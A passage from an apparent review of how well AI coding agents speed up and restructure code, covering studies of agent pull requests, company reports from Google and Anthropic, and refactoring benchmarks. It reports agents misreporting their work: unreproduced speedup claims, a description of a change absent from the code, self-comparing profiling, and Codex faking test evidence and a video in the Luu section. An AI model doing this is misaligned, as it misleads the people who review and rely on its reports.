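        if slot.start < start < slot.end:
            ...

# after: go back from the latest boundary, stop at the first earlier one
for start in new_starts:
    for boundary in reversed(sorted_boundaries):
        if boundary < start:
            previous = boundary
            break
```

Devin reported that the time fell to about 70 milliseconds, an 85-fold speedup, and added a test that failed if 2,000 date ranges took more than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the pull request, but nobody reported re-running the measurement.

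The claim is plausible, since the old code clearly did unnecessary work. The new test would catch a return to the old loop, but it would still pass if most of the speedup disappeared. A plausible description doesn't establish that a change makes the code faster, though. Maintainers rejected another agent's attempt to speed up cal.com's handling of time zones. When Qi and colleagues ran that agent's code, it was 25% slower than the original and returned only half the time slots for one time zone.

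### Why one before-and-after timing can mislead

Ordinary variation between runs can't explain an 85x speedup, but it can easily hide or mimic the gains of a few per cent typical of a mature codebase.

Suppose that repeated runs of the same program take anywhere from 9.75 to 10.25 seconds, a spread of 5%. An agent times the program once, at 10.15 seconds. It then makes an edit, times the new version at 9.85 seconds and reports a gain of 3%. Both times lie within the old version's normal range, so the edit may have had no effect on speed.

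If all times in that range are equally likely, a useless edit will appear to save at least 0.3 seconds about 8% of the time. If an agent tries 20 useless edits and times the code once before and once after each one, it has roughly an 80% chance of seeing at least one apparent saving that large. If it keeps every edit that produces a lower time, it will keep about half of the useless ones.

Repeating the comparison helps a lot. Suppose the agent alternates between the versions until it has ten pairs of runs, and the new version saves the following numbers of seconds (a minus sign means that it was slower):

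0.30, −0.14, 0.22, −0.25, 0.08, 0.31, −0.19, 0.02, −0.06, 0.21

The average saving is 0.05 seconds. The standard deviation *s*, which measures how much the savings vary, is 0.21. A 95% confidence interval, the usual way to express the remaining uncertainty, is then

average ± 2.26 × s / √10 = 0.05 ± 0.15 seconds,

where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for ten measurements. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 1% slowdown to a 2% gain. The first pair, on its own, would have suggested 3%. If the average saving had been 0.30 seconds with the same variation, the interval would have run from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, which is good evidence of a real gain. Small gains need many more runs, because the interval shrinks only with the square root of their number. Measuring this program's saving to within half a per cent would take about 70 pairs.

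Alternating the versions matters because a machine's speed varies over time. If the test runs the old version ten times and then the new one ten times, and another job on the same computer finishes halfway through, the results will show a consistent but false gain, which may even have a narrow confidence interval. When the runs alternate, the change affects both versions about equally.

Reporting only the best run can be misleading. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, timed a Java program 30 times with each of five garbage collectors, which free memory a program no longer needs. Judged by its fastest run, one collector clearly beat another, but many of its other runs were less impressive, and the confidence intervals for the two collectors overlapped. Only four of the 50 research papers on Java performance that they surveyed gave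 confidence intervals.

Rented cloud machines make the problem worse. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) explains that virtual machines of the same advertised type may run on different hardware, and that other customers' work can slow them down. *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?* (Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner, 2019) found that running both versions on the same machine in random order could reliably detect slowdowns of 10% or less, which is still far from detecting 1%. *ElastiBench* (2024) warns that a change of 3% to 10% measured in the cloud may not be real even when it is statistically significant. Some of the evidence on cloud noise is old, and *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025) questions how much of it still applies, but research cited in *AdapBench* (2026) still found differences of up to 15% for the same workload on Google's cloud over several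 months.

A speedup can also be repeatable but unrelated to the idea behind the edit. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, built one benchmark program 33 times, changing only the link order, the order in which the compiled files go into the finished program. Depending on that order, a stronger compiler setting appeared to make the program 7% slower or 8% faster. They also varied the size of the environment, the text settings that the operating system loads into memory with every program. Adding unused text to it often changed a tiny test program's running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

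Both changes move code or data in memory, which can affect how well the processor's caches work. An agent's edit can do the same by accident, and running the same two builds repeatedly would not reveal it. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring in many randomly varied set-ups instead. The processors they tested are long out of date, but the speed of modern ones still depends on where code and data sit in memory.

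### Fifty-three fixes, run again

Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 pull requests that six agents (Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Jules) had opened by late October 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Filtering for performance-related wording left 7,660. Two language models classified each of these, with a third settling disagreements, and selected 1,613. Two of the researchers then read all 1,613 independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. That left 1,262 requests whose main purpose was to fix a performance problem in the product. Maintainers had merged 625 of them, 157 were still open, and 480 had been closed without being merged. The study counts those 480 as rejected, although Devin closed some of them itself after a week of inactivity.

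They then re-ran two samples, using a stricter procedure for the second:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reported a measurement | Changed a test |
| How chosen | At random, balanced by language | By hand, from fixes that were practical to build and time |
| Number run | 23 (of 30 chosen) | 30 |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each of three input sizes, interleaved |
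| Needed to pass | At least half the claimed gain | At least 5% faster, clearly beyond noise, and compatible with any number claimed |
| Passed | 6 | 18 |
| Some gain, but too little | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

For the rejected fixes, "half the claimed gain" means that a claimed 3x speedup had to be at least 2x. A claim without a number needed a speedup of at least 1.2x.

The median speedup among the rejected fixes was 1.02, or practically nothing. Six of the 13 failures made the code slower. One agent claimed a speedup of two to seven times for a function that removes duplicate file paths, but with 1,000 paths the new version took two and a half times as long as the old one. Another agent added a cache to an extension for the 3D program Blender and made one benchmark 57 times slower. In its own profiling, the agent had compared the new code with itself. In a third case, the pull request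 described a change to how a program is split into files, but the submitted code did not contain it, and the built program was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

Some of the rejected fixes were valuable. One cut a project-planning chart's redraws by a factor of 37, and another cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27. But of the ten fixes that delivered at least some of the promised gain, two broke something. One of these made a tool that helps agents use web pages 1.19 times faster, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 clickable elements on a test page.

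The merged fixes did better, with a median speedup of 1.8, but the results often depended on input size. Eight of the 30 were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. One fix to a Java library replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search. The new version was 9% slower with the four keys in the agent's own test and 4.8 times faster with 600 keys.

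That fix also introduced a bug, which the project later corrected. A binary search works only on a sorted list, so if a user added keys in descending order, the new code could fail to find a key that was there. Qi and colleagues generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, they found a change in behaviour that the pull request did not mention, on inputs that its tests did not cover. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. One merged change to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let blocked clients back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

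The agents' tests gave little protection against any of this. For 28 of the 30 fixes, the tests also ran on the old code. In 17 of those 28, every test passed on the old code, so the tests could not show whether the speedup existed. Only two of the 30 fixes came with a test that the old code failed because it was too slow. In one unmerged fix, a new performance test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds.

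The two samples can't show whether maintainers are good at recognising real speedups. The 18 out of 30 for merged fixes and the 6 out of 23 for rejected ones aren't comparable, because the two groups had to meet different requirements and went through different tests. The samples are also small. Even if the 23 rejected fixes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of claims that hold would run from about 13% to 46%. For 16 of them, the Claude Opus agent that did the re-run made up the workload, which may have missed the situation in which the fix helps. Three runs per version are also too few to judge a small gain, though they are enough to detect a 57-fold slowdown. The researchers needed merged fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which favoured small changes whose gains vanish easily, so 9 failures in 30 may overstate how often merged fixes fail.

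All of these agents are also more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar re-run for the models of late 2026.

### What predicted a merge

Whether maintainers merged a fix depended heavily on the project's history with agents. They accepted 37% of fixes from an agent new to the project, 31% if it had submitted work there before without success, and 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. The acceptance rate was 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests of any kind, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90%.

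The evidence in a pull request made no detectable difference to whether maintainers accepted it. They accepted 51% of fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that changed no tests. Rejected fixes were slightly more likely than merged ones to include a measurement (20% against 15%), but the difference was no longer clear once Qi and colleagues accounted for the agent and the project's history. The cause of the slowness made no difference either. Deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones (26% against 15%), and this was the only code property they recorded that still differed within both agents and projects.

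In one case, Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents, because they added the same results to the model's prompt twice. No human approved the pull request, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved that pull request in seven minutes, and its author merged it seven minutes later.

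Some of the people who merged these fixes had also started the agent. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's account, and for each of these agents, that same user did over 80% of the merges. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. But the new code never set the variable that it checked before reusing the data, so zooming still recalculated it every time.

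The maintainers may still have been responding to something in the code. The researchers gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair containing a merged and a rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and it picked the merged fix in 33, though it may have seen some of the outcomes in training. It often flagged fixes that added unnecessary complexity. But judging code by its simplicity doesn't test its speed, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests.

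The number of merged pull requests is a poor measure of how many improvements an agent has found, because it includes fixes that do nothing and leaves out real improvements that maintainers rejected.

### Agents' requests compared with people's

People don't document their performance claims much better than agents do. Peng and colleagues' sample covers December 2024 to June 2026 and contains 1,130 pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' and 73.3% of the people's.

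This gap does not necessarily mean that the agents' code was worse. In five projects that received many pull requests of all kinds from both agents and people, Qi and colleagues found an even larger gap, with 41% of agents' requests merged and 80% of people's. Much of the difference arose because human developers often merged their own work without anyone's approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

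In Peng and colleagues' study, over 80% of the pull requests from agents, and over 80% of those from people, offered some evidence for their claims. Among these, 46.1% of the agents' requests relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 57.2% of the people's. Most of the others relied on reasoning from the code that the new version should be faster. Only about half the requests in each group gave any figure for performance, and fewer gave figures for drawbacks such as higher memory use. Of 96 requests that reported a speed gain from storing data for reuse, only 17 also reported an increase in memory use.

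Agents have since caught up with people in their use of benchmarks. Among agents' pull requests that included evidence, the share relying mainly on a benchmark rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, slightly above the 58.7% for people. An earlier pilot study of 407 pull requests, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found that agents were less likely than people to offer any evidence, at 45.7% against 63.6%. One agent in the pilot claimed a 7,400-fold speedup and supplied no benchmark code.

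Neither study re-ran any of the newer claims, so it isn't clear that they are more reliable. Peng and colleagues point out that agents may have learned to imitate the way people report benchmarks without measuring any more carefully.

The changes were often modest. Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?*, examined 1,254 edits from 216 of the agent requests in the pilot's data. Changed names appeared in 37.0% of the edits, new objects or imports in 26.4%, and changed data types in 22.7%. Many of the names changed because an agent replaced a library with a faster one, such as chalk with picocolors, both of which colour terminal text. A few requests with many such edits can dominate these percentages. The categories also describe only the form of an edit, so an algorithmic improvement, such as replacing a list with a hash table, might count only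 as a changed type.

Peng and colleagues' larger study gives a better idea of how often agents improve algorithms. They classified 21.2% of the agents' pull requests as changes to the algorithm, almost the same share as people's 20.8%. Better use of memory was the most common category in both groups, at about a third. Agents used 44 of the catalogue's 59 optimisation patterns, and people used 43.

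This similarity may mean that agents have become as capable as human developers at this work. But as Peng and colleagues note, agents may also have learned from human code which opportunities to look for, and would then share people's blind spots. Restructuring loops, for instance by merging two that go over the same data, may be one such blind spot. It was the least common category, with only four agent pull requests, although compiler researchers have known for decades that it can make programs faster.

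## Reports from companies and individual engineers

People who run an agent on their own code can report details that a pull request leaves out, such as what they asked for, how long the agent worked and which of its changes they threw away. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) give an unusually full account of this kind in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They work at Google and ran the agent on the company's Agent Development Kit (ADK). ADK is an open-source Python framework that companies use to build and deploy agents, and it has about 205,000 lines in nearly 800 files.

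### Six proposals from an overnight run

The team gave the agent a goal instead of a slow function to fix. The prompt began "Make ADK add no noticeable overhead to any agent" and covered start-up, long sessions, and systems with several agents. The agent had to leave the public interface and the model's input unchanged and, for each change, add a test that would catch a later slowdown or breakage.

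The first round took about two hours. The agent wrote a benchmark within seven minutes and spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before it edited ADK's code. It found that ADK wasted time copying stored conversations and importing packages. But one of its edits subtly changed the public format of ADK's authentication data, and its new copying code mishandled some of the stand-in objects that tests use. The agent also ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 tests and left its measurements out of the pull request.

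For the second round, the team added its written review guidelines to the repository and switched on a mode that reminds the agent of its goal during a long run. The agent then worked unattended for 11 hours. It began by reading 12 guideline files and timing four workloads, including a 200-step conversation and an app in which 20 sub-agents hand tasks to one another. Three minutes before the end, while checking its own changes, it found a bug in a cache it had added. It then reran all 16,892 tests and stopped.

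The resulting pull request contained six optimisations across 32 files. Google's reviewers shipped two and rejected four.

The first shipped change concerned the service that keeps conversations in memory. In simplified form:

```python
# before: copy the whole conversation, then select
events = deepcopy(session.events)
return [e for e in events if wanted(e)]

# after: select first, and use a faster copying routine
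return [fast_copy(e) for e in session.events if wanted(e)]
```

Suppose each step of a 200-step conversation adds one event, and the caller wants only the last ten events at each step. The old code copies 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 events in total, and the new code copies about 2,000. This is an algorithmic improvement for such a caller because the number of events copied now grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than to its square.

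But an agent often needs the whole conversation, and then selecting events before copying them saves nothing. Weale and colleagues report that the time ADK spends preparing a session fell by about 40% after both 50 and 150 turns. If most of the gain had come from copying fewer events, the percentage would probably have risen with the length of the conversation. The gain more likely came from the faster copying routine, which is implementation tuning. Users may not notice the speedup, because waiting for the model's answer usually takes much longer than preparing the session.

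The second change sped up ADK's first import by 21% by loading some of its heaviest packages only when needed. Previously, even a simple text agent loaded code for live video, tracing and web servers. In March 2026, seven months earlier, a contributor, 9chait9 (2026), had already proposed the same technique to shorten ADK's import time. The agent still had to do the tedious work of tracing what relied on the old behaviour across 40 files so that the change would not break existing apps.

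Both shipped changes address bottlenecks that the agent had found in the first two hours. The longer run made those changes ready to ship, but none of its other proposals passed review.

The four rejected proposals may have been real speedups, since reviewers may turn down a change that makes a program faster if it is too complicated for what it gains or could break other people's code. The altered authentication format from the first round, for example, would justify rejecting even a large speedup. Two of the six proposals shipped, so the agent's precision could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the other four made the program faster, to 100%, if they all did but had unacceptable drawbacks.

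In either case, a team that trusted the agent completely would have merged all six. Experienced reviewers rejected most of what the agent proposed, even though it had read the guidelines, measured its work and run every test.

### The second list for claude.ai

Anthropic's work on claude.ai in August 2026 was much larger in scale. Wang and colleagues merged more than 3,000 changes in a two-week sprint, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 5.5. The agent looked for bottlenecks, built benchmarks, wrote the changes and watched each release. People set the goals, decided on trade-offs and approved every change. Wang and colleagues report no rollbacks and no incidents that affected customers. But they merged more than 200 changes a day, so most approvals were probably much quicker than Google's review of ADK.

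The team measured four common activities: launching the app, starting a conversation, opening an old one and sending a message. Across products and platforms, these gave thirteen measurements, which improved by a factor of 3.1 on average. A fresh load of the website, for instance, went from 3.1 seconds to 0.55. (These are 75th percentiles, so three quarters of loads were at least that fast.)

Some of these gains came from changing when the work happens. The 0.55 seconds is the time until a user can type. The team shortened it by putting a ready-made text box into the page itself, so people can start writing while the rest of the app loads. This doesn't mean that the whole page loads 5.6 times faster. The app also starts fetching a conversation when the user's pointer moves over its name, before the click that starts the timing. Both changes reduce users' actual wait as well as the measured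 time, but the second creates extra work whenever someone moves the pointer over a conversation and doesn't open it.

The sprint began with about twenty projects that the team had picked by hand. The agent estimated how many milliseconds each would save, and the team added up the estimates to set its targets. By the third day, the team had met twelve of its thirteen targets. The agent then proposed further work, which grew into full projects and took the results far beyond the original targets. The team set new targets and asked the agent what they had not yet explored, inviting "WACKY ideas".

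The later projects show that the first list was incomplete. Nobody had put these improvements on it, although the team knew the product well and had spent time choosing what to work on. Meeting the targets early doesn't show this, since the agent may have underestimated the savings. The team was mainly responsible for the omissions, and the agent helped to correct them. But there is no more reason to think the second list is complete. The agent found more improvements when the team asked again, and it might have found still more if asked a third time.

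New ways of measuring performance also gave the agent new places to look for improvements. One engineer asked whether they could count the instructions a program executes instead of timing it, and the agent suggested Valgrind, a tool that runs a program on a simulated processor. If the program is set to behave the same way each time, one run is enough, whereas timing might take dozens of runs to reveal a gain of half a per cent. Instruction counts can also mislead because they leave out time spent waiting for memory, but a team that relied only on timings would probably have missed some of the smallest improvements.

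Both companies were describing their own models, and Google ran its experiment for the launch of Gemini 4 Argon. Specialists had not spent years tuning either program. Google released ADK only in 2025, and Wang and colleagues agree with the users who had complained that claude.ai was slow.

Google also reports some success with older code. Its agents, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, contributed faster routines to Eigen, a long-established C++ library for linear algebra. They also doubled the insertion speed of ParlayHash, a hash table library, and reduced its memory use by 25%. The projects accepted these changes, which is better evidence than a company's benchmark alone, although acceptance doesn't guarantee that anyone else repeated the measurements.

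### Getting an agent to keep going

The claude.ai team kept its agent working by raising the targets. Woolf's September 2026 post, which covers months of Rust experiments, describes a similar approach in an early experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped early with the prompt "as fast as it can be", but kept working after Woolf changed the prompt to give a numeric target.

The better prompt also told the agent to run the benchmarks before changing anything, so that it would compare every later result with the same starting point. Otherwise, an agent can report a gain over its previous version without noticing that both are slower than the original. The benchmarks covered several input sizes, because a change that speeds up work on small data sets may slow it down on large ones. The prompt also forbade the agent to tamper with the benchmarks.

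Woolf reports that, with these instructions, the agent stopped only when it could not meet a target. That is a better reason to stop than reaching an arbitrary point, but it still depends on the agent's own judgement that the target is out of reach.

Woolf also forbade "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer takes over some memory checks from the compiler, while acknowledging that this might rule out the fastest code. Most companies have similar restrictions. An agent that found every improvement Woolf's rules allowed would have found all that Woolf needed, but a team with different rules could still have made the code faster.

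Vague instructions caused problems before agents, too. In January 2025, Woolf repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "write better code". The code became faster, but the model also added many useless features, because "better" could mean almost anything.

Sometimes a new model matters more than a new prompt. The engineer mliezun (2026) had used Rust to write a very slow interpreter, a program that runs code written in another language, and asked models to keep profiling, editing, testing and timing it for as long as there was room for improvement. Until November 2025 this approach always failed, because the models either could not get the profiler working or broke all the tests and never recovered. At the end of that month, it worked with Gemini 3 Pro.

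In another case, which Luu describes, the performance engineer Jamie Brandon was preparing for job interviews and tried a performance exercise that Anthropic had once used to test applicants. He then asked Claude to continue from his solution, and it got a much better result. He had thought of many of Claude's optimisations but had not yet tried them. Others, he said, were things he would never attempt without weeks to spend on the problem.

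Luu wondered whether Brandon's work had given the agent a head start, and gave the original exercise to a fresh agent, which reached a very similar score. Both agents may have come close to the best possible score, or they may have stopped short of it for the same reason, particularly if they use similar methods. But Brandon, who was good enough to receive a job offer, clearly left a lot of room for improvement in his own solution.

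### A hundred and twenty experiments on Liquid

Liquid, a template engine that fills web pages with data such as product names and prices, is more mature than any of these programs. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, created it in 2005. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) describes a pull request that Lütke opened in March 2026 with a long series of optimisations by a coding agent. The agent used a version of autoresearch, Karpathy's method of running one automated experiment after another. Lütke gave the agent a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and reported the benchmark scores.

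Within two days, the agent had run about 120 experiments, and the pull request contained 93 commits (saved sets of changes). Liquid became 53% faster at parsing and rendering and allocated memory 61% less often.

This is strong evidence that a codebase can be twenty years old and widely used and still have dozens of small improvements left. Willison calls them micro-optimisations, so most of them were probably implementation tuning. Their number also makes them hard to check one by one. Even if "53% faster" means that the running time fell by 53%, spreading the gain equally over 93 commits gives

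1 − 0.47^(1/93) ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8% per commit. The total is far too large to be noise. But a single commit worth 0.8% is easy to confuse with noise, so some of the 93 may do nothing, or even slow the program slightly, while the others carry them along. Maintainers would want to know which, because they have to look after all the extra code.

A pull request is also only a proposal. Three weeks later, on 5 April, the developer cpakman drafted another set of speed changes to Liquid's main branch, which holds the project's accepted work (*Performance*, 2026). The main branch used regular expressions and a general text scanner in some of its busiest parsing code. The draft replaced them with 256-entry tables, one entry for each byte value, so that the program can classify a character with a single lookup. The time to parse and render a set of shop themes fell from 7,983 to 7,045 microseconds.

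If the main branch already contained Lütke's changes by then, the 120 experiments had missed a further gain of more than 10%. If it didn't, the improvements the agent found in March had still not reached Liquid users.

### Confident mistakes

The Liquid agent made many small changes to a design that already worked. Agents can do much worse when they have to choose the design. In the winter of 2025–26, Luu used OpenAI's models to build a program that plays the board game Azul. By Luu's account, it became the strongest Azul program in the world by a large margin, mainly because of its optimisations.

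One of those optimisations was multithreading, which divides the work among several processor cores. Luu's two versions of the program needed completely different ways of doing this. One used minimax, which looks ahead move by move and skips lines of play that earlier results have made irrelevant. If several cores search different lines at once, each may waste time on a line that another core's result would have ruled out. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to the most promising lines, so the cores may all search the same line unless the program directs them to different ones.

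Luu let a model choose the multithreading algorithm a couple of times, and it based its choice on incorrect reasoning. Luu, who had known nothing about game-playing programs, then spent 30 minutes reading about them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, eventually rewrote the algorithm several times.

A mistake like this is hard to correct through the usual loop of editing and timing. A program that divides its search poorly may still play legal moves, pass its tests and run faster than it did on one core. The agent can then keep tuning it, and every small gain will look like progress, although a different algorithm would be much better. Luu estimates that each doubling in speed adds about 100 points to a program's Elo, or chess rating, which means scoring about 64% against the slower version. If a bad algorithm wastes half of the available computing power, the program loses that advantage.

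Luu also had to design a way to judge whether an optimisation was good. Many changes made the program faster but also altered which moves it chose, so timing it could not show whether it now played better. In Luu's experience, current models are poor at designing such experiments, though they optimise well once someone has set one up.

An agent's own test can even be fake. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes asking Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Luu gave Codex a range of dates, and it immediately named a change from after that range. After more wrong answers, it named a more plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When Luu checked by hand, the bug did not behave that way.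 Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the result.

This example involved debugging rather than optimisation, and the model was from 2025. But agents that speed up code often write the benchmark as well as the change, so a false measurement could look just as convincing. Luu still found that the exercise saved a lot of time, because the next change Codex named was the right one. A wrong answer does little harm if somebody checks it, but a team that wants to leave the agent unsupervised has nobody to do that.

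People can also give an agent some of their expertise in advance. Parthiban and Keles, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, describe an effort to reduce the processor time used by several of the busiest functions in the company's most expensive services. People first optimised Go code by hand, for example by restructuring loops and eliminating the compiler's checks that an index lies within a list. Datadog then drew on those optimisations for the rules of thumb behind its optimisation agent, BitsEvolve.

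### What nobody writes up

Counting these reports can overstate how often agents succeed, because people choose what to publish. Suppose 100 teams try an agent on their software and 30 get a real speedup. If half of the successful teams write about it, but only one of the other 70 does, readers will see 15 successes and one failure, which suggests a success rate of 94% when the true rate is 30%.

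Luu's essay gives another reason why many results stay private. Running an experiment with an agent now takes only a few minutes of a person's time, but making the result rigorous takes as long as before, or longer. Luu had therefore been sharing most experiments with only a couple of friends, and began publishing quick write-ups instead. Better agents may make this problem worse, since they increase the number of experiments much faster than anyone can check or describe them.

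Many of the published failures appear in accounts of a later success. The engineer with the slow interpreter described months of broken attempts in a post about the one that worked, and Woolf described a failed prompt to help explain the one that succeeded. Engineers whose agents never make progress have less to write about, so readers hear less about their codebases.

Reports also tend to omit how many attempts preceded the one they describe. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of finding a good speedup in a given run, ten independent runs have about an 89% chance of producing at least one. Someone who reads only about the successful run can't tell whether the agent succeeds every time or one time in five. Google's account of ADK is more useful than most because it describes both rounds, including the faults of the first, and the Liquid report gives the number of experiments. Even with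 these details, a company can still try its model on several codebases and write about the one where it did best.

The number of improvements the agent missed is the hardest figure to get. Google could count the six proposals because the agent listed them, but the pull request couldn't include improvements the agent never thought of. People discovered the known misses by looking again: the claude.ai team asked for more ideas, Brandon gave his solution to Claude, and Luu read about game programs for half an hour. If a team stops after the first successful run, its report will look the same whether the agent found nearly every improvement or only the easiest tenth.

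## Improvements to design

A team that suspects an agent of missing a speedup can look for one, time it and settle the matter. It is harder to show that an agent missed a design improvement, because competent people can disagree about whether a change is an improvement at all. Suppose a shop's software writes two kinds of email:

```python
# before
def invoice_text(order):
    return f"Dear {order.name}, you owe {order.total}."

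def reminder_text(order):
    return f"Dear {order.name}, you still owe {order.total}."

# after
def payment_text(order, reminder=False):
    still = "still " if reminder else ""
    return f"Dear {order.name}, you {still}owe {order.total}."
```

This is a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that doesn't change its behaviour. Both versions produce the same emails at almost the same speed, so testing and timing them can't determine which is better. One maintainer may prefer the merged function because there is less to maintain, while another may prefer two separate functions because either email can be changed without affecting the other.

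Which of them is right depends on what the shop does next, so nobody can measure it on the day of the refactoring. If the shop changes its greeting, the merged version needs one edit instead of two, which removes the risk of forgetting the second. If it adds late fees to reminders, the separate version needs an edit that can't break invoices, while the merged one needs another condition. After a few such additions, `payment_text` would be full of special cases.

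### What researchers measure instead

Researchers measure properties of code that often accompany bad design. One is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus its number of decision points. Others are the amount of duplicated code and the number of "smells", patterns such as very long methods that often indicate a deeper problem.

Some researchers have tried to measure design quality with a single number. In a human study, *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) found that minimum description length matched developers' preferences among refactorings better than the alternatives. Under this measure, the best version of a program is the one that takes the least information to write down. But the measure tends to reward merging repeated code whether or not the copies are about to diverge, and the disagreement over the shop's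 emails is entirely about whether they will.

### Agents that have to live with their own designs

Another approach is to test agents on successive changes to their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and has to extend that program. It can't see the tests or later requirements, and it keeps no record of its earlier reasoning.

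One problem asks for a code search tool that at first searches only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent can mostly add to its existing code if it kept its assumptions about Python in one place, but has to keep rewriting that code if it scattered them throughout.

The benchmark scores two kinds of decay. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

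mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions, each with a complexity of 2, 25 lines and a mass of 10, erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67. Verbosity is the share of lines that match a listed wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines.

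Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent repeated almost the same code for each of seven command-line options. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects on GitHub.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program also passes the tests from all earlier checkpoints.

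| Model | Effort setting | Solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.789 | 0.391 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.704 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
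| GLM-5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 0.561 | 0.316 |

First and last place are only eight checkpoints apart. GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than that of the average human project, but the code from all of these models still had much higher erosion. With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote code with a cleaner structure but didn't solve more checkpoints.

The older GPT-5.4 has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.280. Its figures match a run in which Orlanski and colleagues told the model to avoid sloppy code. Their prompt ruled out both "god functions", which do everything, and "a ton of helper methods". The same prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints GPT-5.5 solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

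It is also doubtful that the scores measure design well. If erosion made code harder to extend, agents should do worse at the checkpoint after a high erosion score, but Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018). Erosion was slightly better at predicting the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but program length was much better (0.502), perhaps because long programs come late in a problem, when the work is harder. An agent could also reduce erosion to zero by splitting every long function into arbitrary pieces. The popular library transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly worse than the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplicates a lot of code, but it lets people change one model without breaking another.

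SlopCodeBench tests whether agents keep their own designs sound. Even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence about mature codebases, where an agent has to notice the flaws in someone else's design.

### Finding the flaws in other people's code

In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They collected 100 large refactorings by human developers, which changed 92 files on average, and gave agents the code from before each refactoring. In one version of the task, the agent got a detailed description of the refactoring. In the other, it got only a description of about 38 characters naming a general area to improve, and had to decide for itself what was wrong.

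The score, called alignment, is zero if the agent breaks the project's tests. Otherwise it is the share of automatic checks that the new code satisfies. These checks look for patterns that the developers removed or introduced, and are meant to ignore arbitrary choices such as names.

GPT-5.2 reached an average alignment of 69.6% with detailed instructions and 7.9% when given only the area. Asking it to write a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%. When it wrote several plans and a judge who knew the developers' solution picked the closest one, the score was still only 20.6%.

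An agent that made a different but equally good improvement would score close to zero, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.2 missed over 90% of the design improvements. A second human developer might also score close to zero, but nobody has tested this. Some of the attempts were clearly poor, though. One agent focused on a typo in a class name and ignored the larger problem. Another added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

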